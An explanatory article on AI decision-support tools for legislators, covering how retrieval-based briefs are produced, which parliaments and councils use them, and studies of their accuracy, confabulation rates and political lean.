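# Automated policy suggestions and decision support for legislators

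## What do these systems do for a legislator?

A decision-support system is software that gathers, condenses or ranks information for a person who formally makes the decision. Parliaments, councils and individual politicians now use such systems to summarise documents, list options, suggest policies and draft amendments. Most recent systems run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They usually produce a brief, which gives a legislator a summary, a set of options and sometimes a recommendation before a decision. Researchers have seldom studied elected members directly, so much of the evidence on how these briefs affect decisions comes from studies of civil servants, laboratory subjects and earlier government computer systems.

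A councillor in England with a full-time job might sit on a committee that will vote on a new transport plan, which runs to 400 pages with its appendices. Under Section 100B of the Local Government Act 1972, the council must normally open reports to inspection at least five clear days before a meeting, so she has about a week to read it. At two minutes a page, that would take more than thirteen hours. If she has four free evenings of two and a half hours each, she has only ten hours, and the meeting will cover other business too.

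She is invented, but her situation is common. *Local government reorganisation "a timely opportunity"*, an article in Local Government Lawyer, summarises a survey for the Local Government Association in which many English councillors said they needed around 35 hours a week to do the job well. Only 5% got at least 80% of their income from the allowance. Welsh councillors work 28 hours a week on average, many of them on top of another job, according to official research reported by Nation.Cymru. Papers can also arrive much less than a week before a meeting. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that members of Auckland Council's transport committee received updated documents at 8.37 for a meeting at 10 that morning. One member thought some of the numbers were wrong and called the timing "just hopeless".

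### Who filters already, and why someone must

Other people have gone through the plan before the councillor opens it. Council officials wrote it and attached a covering report with a recommendation. Her party group has probably agreed on a position. The bus company has sent her two pages on the routes it cares about. A member of a national parliament would also have personal staff and perhaps a research service. Lobbyists do more to help legislators than the word "lobbyist" suggests. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) modelled lobbying as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators chosen by the lobbyist, whereas earlier theories had treated it as vote-buying or persuasion.

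The economist Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), explains why nobody in her position can do without such help. It lists what the classical model of rational choice requires of a person. She must know every alternative open to her, compute what would follow from each, be certain how she will value those consequences now and later, and compare them all on one scale, however unlike they are. For the transport plan, she would need to know every plan the council could have written and have a common measure for cleaner air, bus fares and lost parking spaces. Nobody can meet this standard even in chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bounded Rationality* repeats Simon's observation that solving the game exactly would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

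Bounded rationality is Simon's name for choice under these limits. People have to search for alternatives because they don't start with a full list, and they have a rough idea of how good an outcome has to be. They stop at the first alternative that meets that standard, which Simon called satisficing. The standard rises when good alternatives are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. People also divide the work among specialists, and Simon regarded the large organisations of business and government as a way of coping with the limits of human minds.

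More staff does not remove the problem of information overload. In *Surviving Information Overload*, Walgrave and Dejaeghere (2016) start from the observation that information in politics is not scarce. Politicians therefore have to select from it, and the study uses interviews with 14 Belgian party leaders and ministers to examine how they do so.

Even an honest person, though, filters information from a point of view. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon watched two officials quarrel over a playground budget although they seemed to agree on what the recreation programme was for. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children play under adult guidance, and each judged spending on that basis. Simon and a colleague later gave executives a written case about a company and asked them to identify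 its main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives mostly found a problem of internal organisation. These were business people, but a highways engineer and a public health official might likewise summarise the same transport plan in good faith and give a councillor two different documents.

Simon also proposed a test for any new filter. In a 1971 essay that the blog Conversable Economist (2015) quotes at length, he argued that information consumes its recipients' attention, so a computer or a new office reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. A four-page brief that replaces 400 pages passes this test, but a chatbot that adds thirty pages of commentary to a plan the councillor still has to read fails it, even if the commentary is good. The burden on a legislator also depends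 on cognitive load as well as reading time. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention, and it can be higher for four dense pages that compare five options against six criteria than for forty pages of plain narrative.

### From support to suggestion

Software can take on five tasks with the transport plan: sorting what the public said about it, summarising it, listing options, recommending one, and drafting text. Sorting public input has the longest record. In *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Medaglia (2025) describes Decide Madrid, a website where residents propose policies to the city council. Language-processing software there grouped the participants and clustered and summarised their proposals, which eased the overload common on such sites. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom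 and de Villiers-Botha (2026) judge that drafting is perhaps what these models currently do best in policy work.

The tasks differ in how much they let the software shape the substance of the decision. A policy suggestion is a course of action that the system itself proposes, not a summary of what others have proposed. Most of the five tasks can be done with or without a policy suggestion, depending on what the councillor asks for and what she gets back.

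| Task | Support | Policy suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting public input | Groups 1,900 consultation replies by subject | Proposes a remedy that no reply contained |
| Summarising | Condenses the officials' case for the plan | Adds that the council should go further |
| Listing options | Repeats the three options in the plan | Adds a fourth that nobody had put forward |
| Recommending | Reports that officials prefer option B | Ranks option C first |
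| Drafting text | Words an amendment she has described | Chooses what the amendment should change |

A legislator's choices are hardest to separate from the software's when the software drafts text. Suppose a councillor asks for an amendment that delays a bus lane until after a review. The software returns a draft that sets the review at 24 months and puts a named official in charge of it. The councillor asked only for the delay, but those two details may affect the bus lane more than the amendment's stated purpose does.

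*Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* (Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed uses in at least 14 countries and the European Parliament and found them "purely assistive", meaning that the software supports people and does not decide for them. This common reassurance only addresses who casts the vote. A system that invented an option, ranked it first and wrote the amendment would also count as assistive, provided a human then voted on it.

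### How a language model produces a brief

A language model on its own has no access to a councillor's transport plan, so developers usually combine it with a search over stored documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Palmirani and colleagues report that the European Parliament's archive assistant, Archibot, uses this technique with an index of more than 100,000 documents. Chile's Chamber of Deputies has built the same technique into its CAMINAR platform.

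Before anyone asks a question, staff or a supplier load the documents into software that cuts them into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages on related subjects get similar lists. When a councillor types "What does the plan mean for Mill Road?", the software converts her question in the same way and finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. It then sends the model a single text containing those passages, her question and standing instructions from the supplier, for example on length and tone.

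The model then writes the brief one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, in a loop described by Fourie and colleagues. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program randomly draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce a different brief each time. The probabilities derive from training, so wording and ideas that were common in the training text are more likely to appear, and those that were absent from it are largely absent from the brief unless the retrieved passages supply them.

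Five choices determine what the councillor sees when a system cuts 400 pages to four. People make some of these choices when they design or configure the system. Others result from a similarity score or a length limit that nobody thought of as a political decision.

The software has to select which documents to retrieve. If the plan's cost appendix refers to Mill Road only as "Corridor 4", a search for the street's name may miss it. Palmirani and colleagues list several problems specific to legal material. A program that compares texts can treat "art. 3" and "art. 13" as similar even when their contents are unrelated. It can also give a repealed act as much weight as its replacement unless someone has recorded when each was in force. Many provisions also depend on a definition in another law, which the search has to retrieve too.

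A short summary of a public consultation has to leave something out. If nine hundred drivers object to a bus lane and forty disabled residents explain that they can no longer reach the pharmacy, a two-line summary can report the larger group's complaint, report the more serious one, or combine both into "concerns about access".

The material that the system keeps includes an option set, which is the list of alternatives shown to the decision-maker. These may be the same three options that are in the plan. If the councillor asks a more open question about what could be done about congestion, the system's tendency towards common text makes it more likely to suggest road pricing and bus lanes, which are widely covered in planning literature, than a scheme that one neighbouring town tried last year, which is hardly mentioned there.

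The order of the options can also determine which one Simon's satisficer chooses, though it would not matter to a reader who compared them all with equal care. Suppose the councillor would accept anything that cuts peak traffic by a tenth without closing the high street, and that options B and C both do so. If she stops at the first acceptable option, she will choose whichever of the two the brief lists higher. This follows from the theory, but how strongly it holds for people reading real briefs is a question for experiments.

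Finally, the brief may recommend an option. The model generates the sentence "Option B offers the best balance" in the same loop as every other sentence. A capable model may work through the plan's figures first, and a system can pass them to a calculator. But the recommendation still depends on how much weight a minute saved for drivers gets relative to a minute saved for bus passengers. If neither the councillor nor the supplier set that weighting, it came from the model's training, and nobody wrote it down.

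These choices concern one councillor's reading, but a council also has an agenda, which is the issues and alternatives it considers and the order in which it takes them. If most members of the committee use the same system, the options it presents can become the committee's agenda without anyone moving a motion. Whoever configures the system would then have a form of agenda control, the power to influence an outcome by choosing what is considered.

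### Older models that calculate

Governments used computers to inform policy long before language models existed, mostly by running simulations. The user supplies a policy and the simulation computes its effects. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates how a significant bill would change the federal deficit. Palmirani and colleagues mention one of its tools, the Policy Growth Model, which analyses how economic growth and the federal budget affect each other. The councillor's plan is probably based on a traffic model of this kind. She can use that model to estimate what would happen if Mill Road closed to cars, but it can't suggest the closure.

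Some of the older tools did recommend decisions, however. Simon recalled that the operations researchers of the Second World War and their successors in management science needed methods that could make or recommend decisions with the data and computing power they had. They either simplified the problem until they could compute the best answer, or used a more realistic model and accepted an answer that was good enough. In one project, Simon and his colleagues assumed that all of a company's production costs followed quadratic curves, which reduced an intractable scheduling problem to a simple rule. The rule was optimal only under that assumption. But the assumption and the goal were both written out as equations, so anyone who disliked the recommendation could challenge either one.

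A language model will also answer the councillor's question about closing Mill Road, but its answer can be mistaken for a traffic model's forecast. Medaglia describes a study in which researchers had a language model write and rewrite scenarios of how the European Union's AI Act might affect work, well-being, social cohesion and security. Such scenarios can help people think of effects they had missed, but they are generated text, and a paragraph predicting 12% less traffic reads the same whether or not the figure came from a traffic model. Palmirani and colleagues consider predictive modelling of bills the parliamentary use likely to influence decisions most. That seems right for a number such as a deficit estimate, which arrives late, once a bill exists, but a suggested option can influence decisions much earlier, before there is a bill to model.

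### Relief and entrenchment

People who favour these systems and people who fear them mostly make different claims. The relief claim is that the software gives overloaded legislators time and understanding they would otherwise lack. The councillor, for example, votes on a plan whose main points she knows, whereas last year she would have skimmed the covering report and followed her group. The entrenchment claim is that the software lets whoever shapes the suggestions shape the law without answering for it. Accountability here means a duty to explain a decision to a body or public that can question it and impose consequences. The councillor has that duty towards her voters, and the committee can summon the officials who wrote the plan, but it is less clear who could be summoned to explain a similarity score. Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for every decision to which a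 model contributed.

Both claims can be true of the same brief. The councillor saves nine hours, but in those hours she would have made some of the five choices herself. The less she goes back to the 400 pages, the more work she is spared and the more the brief's selection matters. It matters even more if she is prone to automation bias, the habit of following automated advice despite evidence against it. However, the work saved and the importance of the selection need not rise together. A councillor who previously had only the officials' summary and the bus company's two pages gains a third account of the plan, written by neither of them, and it may be the only one that mentions the pharmacy.

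## Which parliaments and councils use them, and for what?

Few legislators can yet get an account of a plan from an AI system that their own institution runs. Most parliamentary AI turns speech into text. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world association of national parliaments, surveyed 115 parliaments and chambers for a 2024 report, and 29% of them used AI for something. Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a fifth of the respondents used AI to transcribe proceedings, 15% for cybersecurity and 10% for translation. Only 3%, or three or four respondents, used it to draft bills and manage amendments.

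Parliaments' interest in AI is rising. The IPU knew of a single case in 2016, and by 2020 a tenth of parliaments were experimenting with early forms of AI. In the 2024 report, 27% planned to use it for drafting or amendments. The survey asked institutions what they had adopted, but they may not know what their members use. Bar-Siman-Tov raises the possibility of "shadow AI", meaning members' private, unreported use of ChatGPT and similar tools. The 3% may therefore be accurate for official tools, but it probably underestimates the share of parliaments with members who draft with AI.

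The IPU's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025) shows what parliaments want from official AI systems. It lists 72 systems contributed by the European Parliament and 11 chambers in eight countries. Each entry describes how a system should work, which doesn't prove that anyone uses it. Seventeen entries cover transcription and translation, and twelve sort documents into categories. The largest group, with 21, is labelled "bill drafting and amendments", though it includes a system in Bahrain that tracks which members are in the chamber. Judging by their stated purposes, about four of the 72 could generate ideas that end up in a law. One helps the Italian Senate's staff draft amendments, and the other three come from Chile's Chamber of Deputies.

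### Sorting and summarising

Ulysses, the AI programme of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, now includes a tool that drafts summaries of bills. Before a deputy reports on a bill, one of the Chamber's legislative consultants summarises everything attached to it: the author's reasons, the amendments, related bills and any substitute text that members have already approved. This can take hours or days, according to *Ulysses* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. New documents keep arriving, and some bills change other bills. The tool writes a first version, which the consultant has to review and supplement as the subject requires. The Chamber wants to reduce the time needed to minutes.

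The consultants who tested the tool agreed on rules for its output, such as how a summary should open, how many words it may have and how to bring in the laws that a bill cites. A word limit forces omissions, as it would in the councillor's four-page brief, but the consultants who set this one know the material and work near the deputies. The developers also had to extract text and tables from old Word files, PDFs and image files, and they found that models varied in their behavior and in how much text they could take in at once.

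Consultants use this tool and most of the others the Chamber has built. The Chamber's entries in the IPU catalogue include software that sends a deputy's request for a new bill to the right group of experts, finds relevant documents for the expert who takes it on, and groups amendments by meaning. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Chamber is also rolling out an internal chatbot, Ulysses Chat, and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. Outside the Chamber, Brazil has developed AI for citizen participation through initiatives such as Brasil Participativo.

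Italy's Senate once received millions of amendments to a single bill from members trying to obstruct it. Its software now groups similar amendments, finds overlaps and flags possible filibusters, so that staff can compare the substance much faster than by hand. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has its own tool that scores how alike two amendments are. According to *Can AI Strengthen Democracy?* (Vigano and Gambacciani, 2026), the offices that organise amendments for the Speaker use this tool, and the Speaker still decides the order of the votes. Internal guidelines require parliamentary AI to use only internal sources, and officials or politicians must review what it produces.

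Grouping amendments can affect a legislature's decision more directly than summarising a bill. For example, one amendment might delay a tax by six months and another might delay it until after a review. If the software scores them as near-duplicates and an official agrees, the chamber may debate them as one idea. An official who reads both will notice the difference, but may not do so when there are several thousand amendments.

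The Italian Chamber has also backed a project called GENAI4LEX-B, which summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Stokel-Walker describes it as supporting research and drafting but doesn't say how many people use it, so it may not be in routine use despite the official backing. New Zealand ran a more limited trial in 2025, when the Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested whether AI could write first drafts of explanatory notes, the clause-by-clause descriptions that accompany a bill. The office called the trial a proof of concept and raised concerns about over-reliance and about who controls the data. Although explanatory notes don't change the law, members who are short of time may read them instead of the bill.

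Finland's parliament has designed a system that summarises documents of between 10 and 1,000 pages and turns the summaries into podcasts. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI error-finder that flagged a flaw in draft legislation on online casinos, which was costing the state about €2 million a month in lost tax. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to consider using such tools, but this is not yet a deployment.

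Some of the best-known government tools do similar work for the executive. The UK government's Incubator for AI built Redbox, which let civil servants summarise documents and ask questions about them. More than 6,000 people used it before the government wound it down. The government's Consult tool, which sorts replies to public consultations, also serves officials. In the United States, a lawyer at the Department of Transportation has described plans to use Google's Gemini to write supporting text for new regulations. MPs benefit from tools like these only indirectly, and may have to scrutinise what the tools helped produce without comparable tools of their own. Vigano and Gambacciani report that the IPU calls the extreme version of this a "shadow legislature", where the executive holds the AI capabilities and parliament struggles to analyse complex files.

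### General assistants

A tool that only groups amendments can't suggest a new tax. Legislators can ask a general chatbot to suggest one, but they can also use it to summarise a report or correct a speech, so a parliament's purchase of a chatbot is weak evidence of how much policy advice its members take from it.

The European Parliament is building such an assistant, the EPGenAI Hub, for members (MEPs) and staff. TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (2026) lists Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and ChatGPT, Mistral Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the available models. The platform is for work with sensitive material that people should not paste into a public chatbot. In July 2026 the Parliament was testing and demonstrating it, and *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the rollout could begin as early as September.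 In November it was still under development, according to *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026).

About 2,100 of the Parliament's staff, roughly 20%, use an AI tool every day. Reports about the Hub often cite this figure, but it is not a count of Hub users. It gives a fair idea of demand among officials but does not show how many elected members use AI, or how often.

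At a meeting in July 2026, several committee chairs complained that MEPs and their assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments. They pointed to a surge in amendments needing translation, recognisable writing styles and occasional citations of laws that do not exist. Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP, told reporters that he understood why colleagues did it, given the workload, but that he saw these tasks as "core democratic functions which voters elected us to perform".

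European Parliament staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but members can use AI for an amendment, a question or a speech without mentioning it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that the administration is preparing new guidelines, which would ask everyone to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check the output. Commercial chatbots will remain available for less sensitive tasks, but the Parliament has switched off the AI features built into its tablets.

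The US Senate lets its offices use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety, McDaniel (2026) reports for the broadcaster NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*. In March 2026 the Senate's Sergeant at Arms approved ChatGPT Enterprise, Google Gemini Chat and Microsoft Copilot Chat, according to *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026). The policy bars agentic tools, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself, if they can reach internal drives, email or other Senate resources on their own. An aide can paste a bill into ChatGPT and ask what is wrong with it, but can't have an agent search three years of the office's correspondence for constituents the bill would hurt.

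This restriction protects confidential material, but it also means the aide has to remember to add any details that set the senator's state apart from others.

Individual offices in the US House of Representatives have bought their own AI subscriptions. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) summarises a CNBC analysis of House spending records for the year to the end of March 2026. About nine in ten dollars of traceable AI spending went to ChatGPT, and Democratic offices spent the most. The records don't include free accounts, so actual use may be more varied. The House has had a chamber-wide AI policy since September 2024. A year later, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would also offer Microsoft's Copilot to up to 6,000 staff.

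If one product does dominate to this extent, offices from opposing parties may start from much the same options, like committee members who share a system. Different instructions could still produce different answers, and the offices may use the chatbot mainly for letters to constituents. Spending records don't show how offices instruct the chatbot or what they use it for.

### Drafting and proposing

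House staff use these chatbots to write bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that four congressional staffers who work on drafting told Politico that AI use was becoming routine there. Outside groups also draft legislation with Claude and ChatGPT, so a member who doesn't use a chatbot may still receive a proposal written by one from a lobbyist, and the text may not show how it was written.

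A few legislators have volunteered that they used AI to help write legislation. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) gives three examples. In 2023 Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly, said he had used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said the same year that ChatGPT had drafted portions of a federal bill. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT in 2024 for part of a law on political deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic recordings or images.

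These examples differ in how much the member left to the software. Kolodin already wanted to regulate deepfakes and turned to ChatGPT for help with drafting because he was struggling to define one, though a definition determines which videos the law covers. Vanel also used the model for research, which can influence a bill's purpose. All three men chose to disclose their use and had some publicity to gain from being early, so their cases are a poor guide to how often legislators use these tools or how they usually use them.

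Chile's official CAMINAR platform includes a bill-drafting assistant that combines several narrower ones. One determines what majority the constitution requires for a bill, another checks whether the bill is admissible, and another looks for related laws. These are legal checks that a good clerk would do. But the IPU catalogue also describes an assistant that argues for or against a legislative text, and a "regulatory impact assistant" that helps to improve or amend a bill so that it is legally correct and feasible. Advice on feasibility easily turns into advice on substance. If a deputy proposes free school meals for every child and the assistant replies that a version for the poorest third would be more feasible, that is a policy suggestion, even if it appears under the heading of legal quality. The catalogue does not cover whether deputies use the assistant in this way.

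Companies sell drafting tools as well. FiscalNote, an American firm, markets PolicyNote, which tracks legislation, helps draft bills and forecasts how likely a bill is to pass. The company says its clients include federal, state and local government agencies. The forecasts deserve as much attention as the drafting because they can influence what a bill says without recommending any changes. A legislator who learns that her bill has a 15% chance of passing, and that a weaker version would have a 50% chance, has a strong reason to weaken it.

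The most ambitious plans are for governments. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said that its AI system would track the effects of laws and regularly suggest changes to them. Two months later he announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. This is the clearest case of policy suggestion anywhere, because the system's stated purpose is to propose new law. However, these are announcements, not evidence that ministers have changed a law on the system's advice. The system would also serve the cabinet, which initiates federal laws, rather than an elected legislature. The country's partly elected Federal National Council has an advisory role.

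In October 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised an AI assistant to each of the 83 members of his Socialist Party in parliament. Speaking in Berlin, he called the assistants the "children" of Diella, an AI system that his government had developed to help people use public services online. He had given Diella the title of minister the month before. Each assistant would follow the sessions, keep a record, tell its member what she had missed while out of the room, and suggest whom to counter-attack. Rama expected them to be working by the end of 2026, but his speech is not evidence that any member has used one. The design is also unusual because it is partisan. The Brazilian and Italian tools serve the parliamentary administration, which works for every party, whereas these would give tactical advice to the governing party.

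Politicians can use chatbots in government without an official system. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini in support of his view that the heads of investigative agencies could attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected that AI answers should not guide government decisions. According to NPR, Lee already held the view and used Gemini to back it up, so the episode is better evidence that politicians cite AI as an authority than that they get ideas from it.

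### Councillors and council staff

Councils also have AI tools, but the named ones mostly serve employees. Minute, another product of the UK's Incubator for AI, takes meeting notes for council officers. Neither Minute nor the Decide Madrid software helps councillors decide how to vote on a plan, although either could affect the papers they receive.

The best-documented case of an elected councillor using such a tool comes from Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. In 2023, city councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. His prompt was 49 words long. ChatGPT returned a complete proposal with its justification, and he put it before his 35 colleagues without changing a word or telling them that ChatGPT had written it. They passed it, and Rosário revealed its origin only afterwards. The council's president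 at first called this a dangerous precedent.

Rosário had the idea of protecting residents from the charge, but ChatGPT filled in the details, as in the bus-lane amendment example. He used a public chatbot, so no register of council software would have listed it.

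## How accurate and how neutral are the briefs they write?

When Rosário's colleagues in Porto Alegre voted on his ordinance, they had only its text to go by. A legislator who opens an AI-written brief is in much the same position, and the brief can mislead her in two ways. It may contain something false, such as a traffic figure that appears nowhere in the plan, which she can catch by comparing the two. It may also favour one side even if every sentence is true, because of what the system left out or how much weight it gave to each piece of evidence. Comparing the brief with the plan can miss this kind of slant.

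### Guessing why a bill exists

Romanian bills come with an *expunere de motive*, an official memorandum that sets out the reasons for the change. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, used these memoranda to test whether language models could serve politicians as advisers. For each of 15 changes to labour law, criminal law and administrative procedure, they gave six models the amended articles, a comparison of the old and new wording and a summary of what was new, but withheld the memorandum. Using a fixed prompt, they asked each model to act as a Romanian legislative expert and write the most likely memorandum, with legal, social, economic and administrative reasons.

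Each model did this five times for each law, producing 75 texts per model and 450 in total. A language model then compared each text with the real memorandum and gave it separate scores from 1 to 5 for covering the official arguments, agreeing with the memorandum on specifics such as law references and statistics, and overall closeness.

| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments covered | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
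| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The three Anthropic and OpenAI models did equally well overall and beat Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run. A parliament running its own model would have gained little by choosing the bigger Llama. The version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored barely higher than the one with 8 billion, and the difference in closeness could have been due to chance.

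Closeness also varied with the kind of bill. Texts for bills that put EU directives into Romanian law or amended procedures averaged 4.53. Texts for politically unusual bills scored worst, with an average of 3.93 for one that set aside money for a particular religious institution. A country that adopts an EU directive nearly always gives the same reason, that it is required to, and its memoranda follow a pattern. The reason for funding one religious institution may be a promise to a religious leader, which the amended articles won't mention. The models supplied a reason anyway, which is confabulation, meaning plausible output with no basis in the sources.

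Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to find the right kinds of argument but fill them with fabricated article numbers, wrong dates and spurious references to institutions, which is why its mark for facts is much lower than its mark for arguments. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap" because they expect a well-built text to discourage busy readers from checking it, though they did not test any legislators or staff.

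Fifteen laws is also a small sample. Each law accounts for 30 of the 450 texts, and whatever makes a law hard to explain affects all 30, so the contrast between routine and unusual bills depends on a handful of cases. The judge is another weak point. It never gave a mark below 3, and it gave Llama 3.3 exactly 4 for arguments in 97% of its evaluations. It also gave higher marks to longer texts (the correlation was 0.56), and the three leading models wrote roughly twice as much as the Llamas, so length may explain some of their lead. Lucau and Voicu also computed how close each text was to the memorandum in meaning, using the kind of number lists that a retrieval system uses to find passages. Those scores had almost no relation to the judge's marks (a correlation of −0.04), so at least one of the two measures must be capturing something other than quality. Lucau and Voicu reasonably trust the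 judge, because good memoranda can use quite different words, but they have no marks from human experts to confirm which measure is better.

The study also treats the official memorandum as the correct answer, though a memorandum is the sponsor's case for the bill and won't mention the promise to the bishop either. A model that wrote that a bill had no good justification would have lost marks, even if it was right and a legislator would have found that more useful than anything in the official text. A high mark therefore means that a model can reconstruct the official case for a bill, which is not what an opposition member wants from an adviser.

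The task also made it hard for the models to avoid inventing a reason, because they had no document that contained the real one and the prompt asked for the most likely one. A parliamentary system with a search function would normally retrieve the memorandum and summarise it. The result therefore applies best to a member who pastes a bill into a public chatbot and asks why the government wants it.

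### Admitting ignorance

A better answer to that member might be "the text doesn't give a reason". How often models decline to answer, when declining is allowed, is something that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in fields that include law, business and health. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for declining. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

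wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, but readers may mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 4%, it answers one or two of the other 40 incorrectly and mostly declines the rest.

Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rates, at 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't prove wide knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, gets the most questions right, 79%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, so its rate is above 50%.

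OpenAI's models guess a lot too. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. OpenAI has since released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets more of the questions right than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the September rates aren't directly comparable with the current ones.

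This test gives the model no documents to work from, whereas a brief-writing system does, so none of these figures is an error rate for briefs. They matter when the system's search fails. If the councillor asks what the plan will cost on Mill Road, and the search misses the appendix that refers only to "Corridor 4", the model can't answer from the text it has. If it declines to answer, she can ask an official, but if it guesses, she might quote the guess in committee. For this purpose, she may be better off with the model that knows less but declines more often.

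### Summaries of documents

The best-known trial of AI summaries of parliamentary material is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, hired Amazon's cloud business to test whether a language model could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. According to ASIC's account, quoted by interest.co.nz, the trial ran from 15 January to 16 February and the inquiry concerned audit and consultancy firms. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* quotes a news report that put the sample at five submissions.

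ASIC had people and an AI summarise the same submissions, and reviewers marked both sets. Riotact (2024) reports that the reviewers found wrong information, missing nuance, misplaced context and overlooked emphases in summaries that turned out to be the AI's. In the marks given in iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*, the gap was widest for listing the places where a submission mentioned ASIC, with a little context. The human summaries scored 15 on this task and the AI's scored 5. Picking out recommendations on conflicts of interest was hard for both, with the humans scoring 8 and the AI 5. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, called the AI summaries "bland".

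The ASIC trial is not good evidence of what current models can do with a consultation. The software used Llama 2, and ASIC shelved it straight after the pilot, as FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reported. Llama 2 is older than all three of the Llama models that came last in Romania, which are themselves well behind today's best models. ASIC said future models would probably do better, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*.

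The design of ASIC's test remains much more useful than its scores, because ASIC used real submissions and compared the model with people who did the same job. The Romanian study has no such comparison, so we cannot tell whether a parliamentary researcher who saw only the amended articles would have guessed the sponsors' reasons any better than GPT-5 did.

Current tests of document work are stricter about errors. Artificial Analysis runs one benchmark, built with the legal AI company Harvey, that contains 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges mark each piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains one serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. That rule would make sense for briefs too, because citing a non-existent law can ruin an otherwise sound amendment. In another Artificial Analysis test, models must find and combine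 information from documents of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The councillor's 400-page plan is probably longer than that, and neither benchmark tests whether models can write what she needs, a short and fair account of a contested proposal.

### Political lean

People use "bias" for two faults: a stable lean, which stays the same whoever asks and however they ask, and sensitivity to the prompt, which makes the lean change with the question. The councillor can allow for a stable lean once she knows about it, as she would with a newspaper. A lean that follows her own wording is much harder to notice, since the brief will tend to match her views.

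Most evidence of a stable lean comes from questionnaires, and Lucau and Voicu summarise several. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models, and most of the answers were left of centre. Another study asked 43 models about the 2024 US presidential race and found that 76% leaned towards the Democrats. In 2025 the software company Promptfoo tested leading models on 2,500 political statements. All scored left of centre, and Claude Opus 4 was the closest to neutral. The models' developers have since released newer ones, which may lean less or differently.

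Lucau and Voicu cite work in which the political orientation of ChatGPT and Gemini shifted significantly with the language of the question. If the same is true of briefs, two members of the European Parliament who ask the same question in Polish and in Swedish could get differently slanted advice from the same system.

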